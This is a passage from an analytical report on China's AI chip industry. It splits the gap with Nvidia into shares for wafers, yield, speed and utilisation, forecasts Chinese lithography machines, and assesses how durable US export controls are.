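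Even if it is, the amount is small. The whole machine has about 1.5 petabytes of HBM, about the same as 5,000 Rubin GPUs, or 70 of Nvidia's racks. Nvidia's suppliers reportedly produce over 1,000 racks a month, which is 70 racks in about two days.

LineShine is also modest as an AI computer. Its 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflops is roughly that of 11,000 H100s, fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that it came fourth on the TOP500's mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work. Matsuoka puts it a few years behind on AI measures and sees it mainly as proof that China can build a complete system from its own parts.

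### Which gaps closed

| Gap | Progress on Chinese chips | Time taken | Firmness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei training its own large models | April 2025 | 6½ years after announcing the Ascend 910 | Fairly firm, though from Huawei |
| Published kernels for DeepSeek's designs | September 2026 | 19 months after the Nvidia versions | Firm: the code is public |
| Post-training a model of 1.6 trillion parameters | June 2026 | About a year after the failed run | Weak: no benchmarks |
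| Serving a DeepSeek model at scale | By December 2026 | Under two years after R1 | Moderate: DeepSeek's own figures |
| DeepSeek pre-training a leading model on Ascend | Planned for 2027 | Open | Unnamed sources |
| Enough chips for Chinese customers | After 2029, on Xu's estimate | Open | A seller's forecast |

Huawei and DeepSeek closed the software gaps faster than the history of CUDA would suggest. Nvidia had spent almost two decades on its software stack, while Huawei and DeepSeek went from a failed run to a working public service in less than two years. It helped that they could check every Ascend kernel against a correct Nvidia one.

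Better hardware also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from know-how. DeepInfer runs on the Ascend 950, which was not available when DeepSeek's run failed. The June post-training is better evidence of know-how because it used the 910C, which was already Huawei's leading chip in 2025. If the announcement is accurate, engineers can now do at least part of what DeepSeek could not on that older hardware. But a different team did the work, and nobody has said exactly which chip DeepSeek was using or which stage of training failed.

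DeepSeek is expected to try again. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on several industry sources, that it will train its next generation on Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives the target as the Ascend 950 in 2027. A successful run would close the largest remaining gap in know-how. A late or cancelled run would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of chips would explain it just as well as a shortage of skill. If DeepSeek publishes V5's utilisation, as it did for V3, that figure would help to distinguish between these explanations, since it depends much less on how many chips Huawei delivered.

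## How much of the gap is know-how, and what forecasts assume

Utilisation is one of five numbers that together determine how much computing power a chipmaker's customers get:

delivered computing power = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Because these factors multiply, several moderate shortfalls make a very large one. Suppose a rival has a fifth of the leader's wafers, half its yield, a third of its peak speed and two-thirds of its utilisation, with the same number of chips on each wafer. The rival then delivers one forty-fifth as much computing power. To find out how much of this 45-fold gap comes from missing know-how, an analyst has to work out how much each of the four shortfalls contributes.

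### Dividing the gap

Subtraction does not work. Closing the wafer gap alone would cut the 45 to 9, a fall of 36, and closing the yield gap alone would cut it to 22.5. Those two falls already add up to more than 45. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the parts add up in any order:

log 45 = log 5 + log 2 + log 3 + log 1.5

In base 2, each logarithm is the number of times the rival would have to double its output to close that gap.

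| Illustrative gap | Size | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 5 | 2.3 | 42% |
| Yield | 2 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Peak speed per chip | 3 | 1.6 | 29% |
| Utilisation | 1.5 | 0.6 | 11% |
| All together | 45 | 5.5 | 100% |

Know-how most directly affects yield and utilisation, because engineers can raise both with the machines and chips they already have. Together they account for about 29 per cent of the gap, so a rival that caught up on both would still be 15 times behind.

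### Estimates for 2026

Some of these invented figures have real counterparts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million GPUs. It converts both to "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. On these figures, Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so its total is 26 times Huawei's. Measured on a logarithmic scale, speed accounts for 58 per cent of that gap and volume for 42 per cent.

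Neither figure isolates the effect of know-how. Peak speed leaves out utilisation, and the number of finished chips already reflects losses from low yield. To separate out yield, it helps to know which part runs short first. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel discussed this in a March 2026 interview. According to Kandek's (2026) notes, a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory.

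SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be enough for 13 gigawatts a year on that ratio, though SMIC's wafers hold only about half as many transistors. CXMT's HBM lines, at the 30,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects by the end of 2026, would be enough for 2 gigawatts even if CXMT matched Korean yields. Memory is the tighter limit, so the product is more informative for Huawei if it starts from memory:

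delivered computing power = memory wafers × gigabytes per wafer × memory yield × peak speed per gigabyte × utilisation

Epoch AI has done most of this calculation for a scenario in which Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much peak speed from each gigabyte, so its total peak speed is nearly 200 times Huawei's. The factor of 73 reflects both wafer output and yield. CXMT's reported yield is 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 for SK hynix, which suggests that yield contributes a factor of about 2.8. The only published utilisation figures to compare are the 30 per cent Huawei reported for its Pangu model and DeepSeek's 44 per cent on Nvidia chips.

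| Gap between Nvidia and Huawei, 2026, Chinese HBM only | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wafers and gigabytes per wafer | about 26 | 58% |
| Memory yield | about 2.8 | 18% |
| Peak speed per gigabyte | 2.7 | 18% |
| Utilisation | about 1.5 | 7% |
| All together | about 290 | 100%, after rounding |

Yield and utilisation account for about a quarter of this gap, close to the illustrative figure. Their share is 29 per cent if CXMT's yield is 20 per cent, and 22 per cent if it is 30 per cent. The utilisation figure is less reliable than the yield figure because it compares different models and Huawei had good reason to report a high number. If Huawei's customers typically reach only half of Nvidia's utilisation, the share rises to about 29 per cent.

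The table leaves out the foreign parts that Huawei uses. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the export ban or on smuggled supplies. The table therefore shows what China could sustain alone, whereas the factor of 26 reflects what Huawei can ship this year.

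Yield gaps also depend on when they are measured, because every new process starts with a low yield. Low and colleagues say that SMIC's 14-nanometre yield rose from 3 to 95 per cent within a year of Liang Mong-song's arrival. If someone had compared SMIC with TSMC at the start of that year, yield would have looked like the largest gap between them.

### A narrow count and a wide count

A quarter of the gap is a narrow count of know-how because it assumes that skill plays no part in the rest. That assumption is wrong in at least three ways.

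Some of the speed gap comes from design. Nvidia's Rubin has about 17.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. Its process fits twice as many transistors into a square millimetre, and its two processor dies are each about twice as large as Huawei's, if they are close to the largest size that can be printed. Density and die size together explain a factor of about 4, which leaves another factor of about 4 for the layout of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power supply. Some of that is architectural skill, which AMD also seems to lack, and some is the lower power use of smaller transistors. If half of the speed gap in the table reflects design skill, know-how's share rises from a quarter to about a third.

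Even die size partly reflects missing know-how. Huawei probably chose small dies because SMIC's yields on large ones are poor, so a manufacturing weakness lowers the chip's performance figures.

The wafer gap, the largest in the table, is also partly a matter of choice. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis's figures imply that CXMT will use only 8.6 per cent of its memory wafers for HBM in 2026. If it used all of them, most of the 26-fold gap would disappear. But ordinary memory is selling at very high prices, and a wafer on which three-quarters of the HBM fails is probably worth more as ordinary memory. If so, low yield reduces the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM as well as the number of good stacks on each one.

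The third problem is the machines. SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography tools, and American rules restrict some of the tools for making HBM. These machines are built with the tacit knowledge of engineers at ASML, Zeiss, Applied Materials and their suppliers. A rival with that knowledge could build the machines itself, given enough time and money, so a wide count of know-how includes it. Counting the whole speed gap as know-how brings the total to about 42 per cent, and counting the part of the wafer gap that comes from missing machines raises it further. The total must still be below 100 per cent, because new factories also take money and years to build, however skilled their owners are.

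A machine gap cannot be divided into a share due to missing know-how and a share due to export controls, because removing either one would soon close the gap. SMIC could buy EUV machines if ASML were allowed to sell them to China, or use Chinese ones if Chinese firms knew how to build them. Each cause is in that sense responsible for the whole gap, so their shares would add up to more than 100 per cent.

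The narrow count better indicates what a rival can gain by hiring process engineers and programmers, while the wide count better indicates how long the rival will stay behind if nobody sells it the machines. A 2021 CSET survey that Low and colleagues cite offers some evidence on the second question. Seven industry experts rated talent with technical know-how about as important to China's chip equipment makers as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. Seven opinions are weak evidence, but they suggest that skill matters more in building the machines than in using them.

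### When China could build its own lithography machines

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in June 2026, Low and colleagues give the most explicit forecast of when Chinese firms will have that skill. Their two milestones are the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips and of Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips or better.

Low and colleagues calculate each date in two ways. In the first, they measure how long the foreign industry took to get from its earliest work to commercial production, and add that time to the year China started. In the second, they find the old ASML machine most like China's newest one and count how many years ASML then needed. They match the Chinese DUV machine that SMIC is testing with ASML's work of about 2007, and the Shenzhen EUV prototype with the demonstration tools ASML shipped between 2006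 and 2008.

Both methods assume that Chinese engineers learn as fast as ASML and its partners did. Dividing the number of years by a different relative speed shows how much the estimates depend on this assumption.

| Milestone and method | Counting from | Years needed | At ASML's pace | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry history | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 | 2022–2029 | 2017–2024 |
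| DUV, closest machine | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 | 2030–2032 | 2029–2030 |
| EUV, industry history | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 | 2030–2036 | 2026–2032 |
| EUV, closest machine | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 | 2033–2034 | 2031–2032 |

Low and colleagues give dates only for a Chinese industry that learns at ASML's pace. An industry learning half as fast would reach commercial EUV around 2050 under the second method.

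The first row is a check on the faster speeds. SMEE, a Shanghai company, began work on DUV machines in 2002. If it had learned twice as fast as the foreign industry, Chinese factories would have been making 7-nanometre chips on its machines for years, but SMEE still has not sold an immersion machine. That record is a weak guide to the future, though. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its factory. Low and colleagues say that ASML's EUV work depended on trials in the factories of TSMC and other customers.

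They list several reasons to expect a faster pace than ASML's. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the liquid xenon it tried in its light source before settling on tin. The third phase of China's state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is among its targets. Chinese demand could also exceed 100 machines a year, while ASML's early EUV customers wanted only tens. But ASML's suppliers were already world leaders when EUV work began, while China's mostly grew out of university projects. Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings used with some older DUV machines.

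Low and colleagues also expect AI to help, because an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, but they think physical experiments will still determine much of the pace. If half of the remaining work is programming, simulation and analysis, and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole job takes 60 per cent as long, and commercial EUV arrives in 2032 or 2033 instead of 2037 to 2039. If AI could speed up only a fifth of the work, it would save about two years.

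### Why the other forecasts seem to disagree

Low and colleagues report that, in the March interview, Patel predicted China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. His DUV date is several years earlier than theirs. If he meant machines in large-scale use for 7-nanometre chips, he was assuming that China would do in five years what took ASML 8 to 11, which is 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast.

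His EUV date barely conflicts with theirs. ASML went from demonstration tools to a full prototype in two to four years, then needed another ten to reach commercial 5-nanometre production. At that pace, China would have a full prototype, which many people would call pre-commercial, between 2027 and 2029, but would not make chips commercially with EUV until the late 2030s.

TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines within two to five years, but no Chinese EUV machine within ten. They place China roughly where ASML was in 2004. Their DUV date is early partly because producing the machines is an easier milestone than using them to make advanced chips. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, but TSMC did not use such machines for commercial 7-nanometre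 chips until 2018. UBS also relies on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers. Patents record only the knowledge that engineers have written down, so their number is weak evidence of whether the parts work together. South Korean experts interviewed by Jo in October also doubted that China could have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

The most optimistic dates have been missed or are close to being missed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* relayed reports that Huawei aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machine in 2026 and to reach volume production in 2027. As of August 2026, Tom's Hardware knew of no chip made with the Shenzhen machine. The Chinese target of 2028 for working chips is compatible with every forecast above, since making a few working chips is far from commercial production.

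China's DUV production will give the first real evidence on speed. China plans to build about 20 immersion machines in 2027, up from about five in 2026, when delays at component suppliers held back production. Twenty would be only 15 per cent of the number ASML supplies in a typical year. But if SMIC used them to make chips for sale, the slower speeds in the table would look unlikely.

A forecast of when Chinese EUV machines will arrive also leaves open how many China will have. According to Kandek's notes, each gigawatt of Rubin GPUs made in a year requires about 3.5 EUV machines, and ASML makes about 70 machines a year. Twenty Chinese machines as productive as ASML's could support about 6 gigawatts a year. With a light source like the 15-watt prototype that Li described, China would need about 140 machines to make one gigawatt a year, assuming exposure took up all of the machines' time.

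### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output assumes that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. For EUV, the closest-machine method supports this even if Chinese engineers learn twice as fast as ASML did, though the industry-history method would allow an earlier date at that speed. The forecast's main assumptions about learning are that CXMT's HBM production will rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that its yields will improve. As a result, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falls from 73-fold to 11-fold. Over the same period, its advantage in peak speed per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, so the total gap narrows only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Memory's share of the gap falls from four-fifths in 2026 to about half in 2028.

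If CXMT's yield in 2028 were twice what Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's output from Chinese memory would rise from about 1 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. Underestimating CXMT's learning by that much would therefore still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

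The unit of measurement matters almost as much. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed, the gap on Chinese memory alone is 71 in 2026 and 32 in 2028.

Early progress has been slower than Epoch AI forecast. Downing found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Epoch AI expected Chinese memory to supply 240,000 Ascends in 2026. Huawei's expected revenue also raises doubt about the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion. That is $8,000 each for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. Either most Ascends sell for much less, orders grew after Huawei's revenue forecast, or Huawei is making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

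*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That fits Epoch AI's figure for Huawei chips with Chinese memory, about 115,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. It doesn't fit the figure for all of Huawei's chips, 880,000, since a hundred times that is nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year.

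Stacking one logic die on another is the part of Huawei's plan that depends most on its own learning, because Chinese companies can buy most of the bonding tools. Huawei hopes stacking will give it the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It is practising on phone chips, which are small and run cool. Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend AI chip before 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies from 2028.

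Huawei has to catch up while the market grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months. At that rate, the factor of 26 between Huawei and Nvidia corresponds to about three and a half years of growth. Doubling its yield would give a producer a one-time gain equal to nine months of growth, and matching Nvidia's utilisation would give Huawei about five months.

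### Owning computing power and making it

A country can own far more computing power than it can make. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The Chinese total included 2.69 million Nvidia chips modified to comply with export rules and 1.9 million Ascends. The projection counts fast and slow accelerators equally and leaves out smuggled ones.

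Estimates in H100-equivalents are more useful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two, made by people who had not seen each other's numbers. The first adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services to get 2.7 million. The second works backwards from what Chinese companies use AI for to get 2.8 million. The person who made the second estimate admits to much guesswork, so the agreement may be partly luck.

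Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The difference from 2.7 million may come largely from rented foreign computing, which lets Chinese developers use chips they neither make nor own.

| Measure | China's share or amount | Includes smuggled chips? |
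|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at the end of 2025, CSIS | 4.6 million, against 14.3 million in the US | No |
| World AI computing power owned at the end of 2025, Epoch AI | just over 5% | No |
| World AI computing power received since 2022, Epoch AI | about 10%, against 72% in the US | Partly, through customs records |
| Huawei's output in 2026 as a share of Nvidia's, Epoch AI | under 4% | Not applicable |

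The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which found that China's share had fallen over time.

CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether one laboratory can get enough chips in one place. It says China could match the largest American training clusters for some years by pooling its chips, even with far fewer overall, until a single model needs millions of them. Evidence from the first large Ascend sites gives this argument limited support. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

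A country's stock of chips can grow much faster than its know-how. CFR calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if Washington allowed their export in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that proposed changes to American rules would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 to 3.54, equal to nearly four years of progress at Nvidia's past pace. Chinese engineering could not improve nearly that much within a few months.

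### Other possible entrants

Outside China, cloud companies have had the most success, mainly because they can buy what they don't know how to make. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined speed of 2 million H100s. That is more than twice the peak computing power Huawei will make all year. Google has worked on TPUs for more than a decade, so a newcomer could not expect the same result quickly.

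For a newcomer, money may be a larger obstacle than skill. Matsuoka calculates that moving a petabyte of data out of an accelerator's memory costs about 17 cents for a company that buys new chips at 2026 prices. For a company that has already paid off its H100s, it costs about 5 cents, mostly for electricity and upkeep. The newcomer's cost is 3.2 times as high, and Matsuoka expects that ratio to fall to 1.9 in 2027 and then rise to three or more because older companies will pay off more of their chips. He gives a newcomer that builds its own chip and data centre a 25 per cent chance of success, a 34 per cent chance of mediocre results and a 41 per cent chance of a loss. These probabilities are his own judgement, but the cost difference would remain even if the newcomer's engineers were as good as Google's.

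The Gulf states are trying to own computing power without making the chips. The United Arab Emirates announced plans in 2025 for a data-centre campus of up to 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI as a customer, and Saudi Arabia set up Humain, a company that buys American accelerators. By Kandek's figures, each gigawatt of Rubin GPUs would use 55,000 advanced wafers, and other countries would make all of them. The Gulf states need money, electricity and American export licences much more than chipmaking skill.

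India is learning to make chips, but not accelerators. Tata Electronics is building a factory in Gujarat for processes of 28 nanometres and older, using technology from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. Like RCA's agreement with ITRI, the project has state money and a foreign company willing to teach. In the next few years it can show at most that Indian staff can run an old process well, several generations behind what an accelerator needs.

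Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is the best test of tacit knowledge among the newcomers. It licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM, sent engineers to work at IBM's research site in New York State, bought an EUV machine and received large subsidies from the Japanese government. It made its first working transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. Of the four gaps, Rapidus has filled three, with the documents, the expert help and the machine, and it has much of the money. But it has never run a factory at volume, and no one can teach it that on a research line. If its yields lag well behind TSMC's at the same point in the life of the process, inexperience will be the most likely reason, though a shortage of customers would also slow its learning.

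## What tacit knowledge means for the durability of export controls

Rapidus could license IBM's process, buy an EUV machine and send its engineers to IBM to learn. American and allied export rules deny Chinese companies all three. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the American rules, issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, and BIS has since tightened some and loosened others. The rules now restrict finished chips, the machines that make them, design software and help from people. A control stops working when its target learns to do without what it blocks, finds a way around the rule, or policy changes in the target's favor.

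### Finished chips

BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H200 reaches 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to sell such a chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, just qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still presumes refusal for that chip and its successors.

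Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay any American order and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units as American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples. Officials decide the rest. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but said in November that it was no longer shipping them, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

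Chinese-owned companies need a licence even for chips they install abroad, as BIS reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). They could still rent chips that somebody else owned, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, little more than a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves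 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

A chip ban takes away computing power at once. The rival then has to learn to get more out of weaker chips, which can take months, or to make its own, which takes much longer. Chip bans have often weakened before the rival learned to do either. The 2022 rules limited chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic and link speed. According to CSIS, American officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip for China that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts, and it blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, then sold the chips as A800s. Officials saw the problem by December 2022 and closed the gap in October 2023. Until then, DeepSeek and others could legally buy the H800, another chip Nvidia made for China.

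A chip sold abroad gives its buyer computing power without teaching them how to make one. The buyer does learn how to use the chip, and DeepSeek learned a great deal from its H800s about fitting a model to hardware.

### Machines and their upkeep

Besides the ban on EUV machines, American, Dutch and Japanese rules restrict the more advanced DUV machines. Some of Washington's power over foreign suppliers comes from the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied it to more chipmaking equipment and added controls on HBM. The controls still have gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) noted that CXMT, the company on which China's HBM mostly depends, was not on the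 main American blacklist and could buy American equipment.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on machines and servicing. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency (*Roundup*, 2026). 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) adds that the bill could cover spare parts and maintenance for machines ASML has already delivered.

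The MATCH Act is not law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. The full House and a Senate committee had approved their own versions of the defence bill by October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act may slip to 2027 because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks it is too broad and needs amending first.

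The clause on servicing matters because a ban on sales does not affect the machines that Chinese factories already own. Lithography machines need constant maintenance. The laser in a DUV machine fires thousands of pulses a second and wears out its own parts, the optics slowly degrade, and the alignment between one pass and the next drifts. ASML's engineers have already seen most faults in other factories, but a fault may be new to the machine's owner.

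Suppose a factory has ten machines that each run 90 per cent of the time, equivalent to nine running constantly. After the supplier leaves, the staff strip two machines for parts and keep the other eight running 70 per cent of the time, equivalent to 5.6. If poorer alignment also cuts the yield from 60 to 50 per cent, the factory makes about half as many good chips as before. These figures are invented, but they show how a factory can lose much of its output even if no machines are taken away.

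After a servicing ban, a Chinese factory's staff could probably take over routine maintenance within a year or two, since ASML trains support engineers in about a year and Chinese factories have had the machines for a long time. Learning to make replacement lenses and laser parts would take longer because it requires the know-how of the companies that supply them. Stockpiled parts would delay the damage, so the ban would probably hurt most a year or more after it began, then ease as Chinese suppliers learned to make each part. The ban on new machines should remain effective longer, into the 2030s on most of the forecasts for DUV and EUV.

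### Design software

The controls on design software have been the least durable so far. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 BIS told makers of electronic design automation software that they would need a licence to sell to China. BIS withdrew the requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnet exports to American companies. China thus got the control lifted through trade pressure, without its engineers having to gain any new expertise.

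If Washington imposed the requirement again, Chinese designers could keep using installed programs until their licences ran out. Many of these programs need a "software key", a code from the vendor that unlocks them, and BIS clarified in December 2024 that its controls cover certain keys. The designers would then need Chinese programs. Much of the expertise in a design program is already explicit, because it consists of code. Matching the program to a factory's process is harder and takes years of comparing the program's predictions with finished chips. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for 14-nanometre chips and older ones. A ban might stop limiting the design of those chips within a few years, but it would limit the design of newer chips for longer.

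Chinese designers also need factories to make their chips. Since 2025, foreign factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November 2026 rule narrows the ways to rebut this presumption. These rules constrain Chinese designers, as the 2022 rules constrained Biren, until a Chinese factory can make the chips.

### Help from people

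Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when no American goods are involved. American equipment makers pulled engineers out of the Chinese memory company YMTC within days. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those employed by Chinese chipmakers.

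If an engineer in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law also treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. BIS left these "deemed exports" out of the licence requirements it created for advanced chips and machines in 2022, although older restrictions still cover some chipmaking technology. The Congressional Research Service lists the training of Chinese staff among the things that remained open in 2025.

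A factory that loses its advisers loses people who can recognise a fault and suggest a cause, so its own engineers have to test more possible causes, which is slow. The restriction on American advisers weakens because the factory keeps what they have already taught and can hire people with other passports. Liang Mong-song is Taiwanese, and the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen do not appear to have needed American help.

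### Whether denial teaches the rival

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that chip bans speed up the Chinese progress they are meant to slow, because Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead. Huawei gains money, customers and practice, while Nvidia loses revenue that it could have spent on research. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, accepts that controls "can at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, but thinks the delay is worthwhile. Critics of the H200 sales likewise want to keep computing power from Chinese laboratories while the United States is ahead.

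Their disagreement starts with demand. In 2014, well before the main controls, China set out to build a world-leading chip industry, and in 2025 Ren Zhengfei told President Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. Beijing would therefore have created some demand for Chinese chips even without the controls. Washington's bans have added to that demand, but Huawei already cannot make enough Ascends to meet it, so the extra orders do not give it more practice.

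The extra demand that controls create for Chinese suppliers matters more for machines than for chips, because it gave Chinese lithography firms the customers they had lacked. ITIF opposes broad bans on chips but supports allied controls on machines because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Yet its argument that controls unintentionally help rivals applies more strongly to machines. ITIF can reasonably reply that lithography takes so long to learn that the help will pay off only in the distant future.

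The argument about money seems weaker. ITIF itself reports that China created a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in 2024, so lack of revenue was unlikely to stop Huawei. For Nvidia, $2.4 billion in a quarter is substantial, more than a third of what it was spending on research and development early in the year. But Nvidia could probably have sold much of the same factory output to other customers, since capacity for advanced chips is scarce.

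The evidence from practice is mixed. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent had trained it on H20s, slower chips that American rules then allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The paper also shows how a training program can help identify the hardware it ran on. The use of Nvidia's communication library rules out AMD's chips, a particular 16-bit format rules out Nvidia's older chips, and a setting for direct data transfer between GPUs rules out Nvidia's consumer cards.

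To train on H20s, Tencent used a mixture of experts, 16-bit arithmetic, and a Microsoft library that splits a model across many GPUs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can defeat controls based on hardware thresholds, but their case supports a narrower claim. The H20 had about three-quarters of the H100's performance and more memory than the common version of the H100, so Tencent had lost fairly little. Scarcity may have pushed Tencent to use its techniques well, but they were already published, many of them American, and using them taught no one in China to make a chip. Gupta and colleagues thought that software for China's own chips would be the biggest hurdle. Huawei and DeepSeek have since overcome part of it, which is better evidence that firms can gain expertise because they are denied chips.

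The value of a delay depends on how far ahead a government is looking. The Council on Foreign Relations considered exports of three million H200s, each roughly equal to an H100 in peak speed. If refusing to sell them raised Huawei's output by a fifth in every later year, Huawei would have to make the equivalent of 15 million H100s before the extra fifth replaced those three million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, it makes about that many in 2030 alone. A government that cares most about the next three years should therefore refuse the sale, even if it believes much of ITIF's argument. One that cares about the late 2030s might decide differently, because the extra practice would keep raising Huawei's output after the H200s had worn out.

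The two sides' real disagreement is over the invented fifth. Several observations over the next few years would help settle that number.

| What to watch | If denial does much of the teaching | If learning is slow or would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of Chinese chipmaking machines | They grow fastest for types that foreigners may not sell | They grow about as fast for types that foreigners still sell |
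| Chinese immersion DUV machines | SMIC sells advanced chips made on them within a few years | They stay in testing into the 2030s |
| Huawei's output of Ascends | It speeds up after new limits on foreign chips | It follows the supply of memory, whatever Washington allows |
| Chinese AI models | They keep pace with American ones on far fewer chips | They fall further behind as training runs grow |

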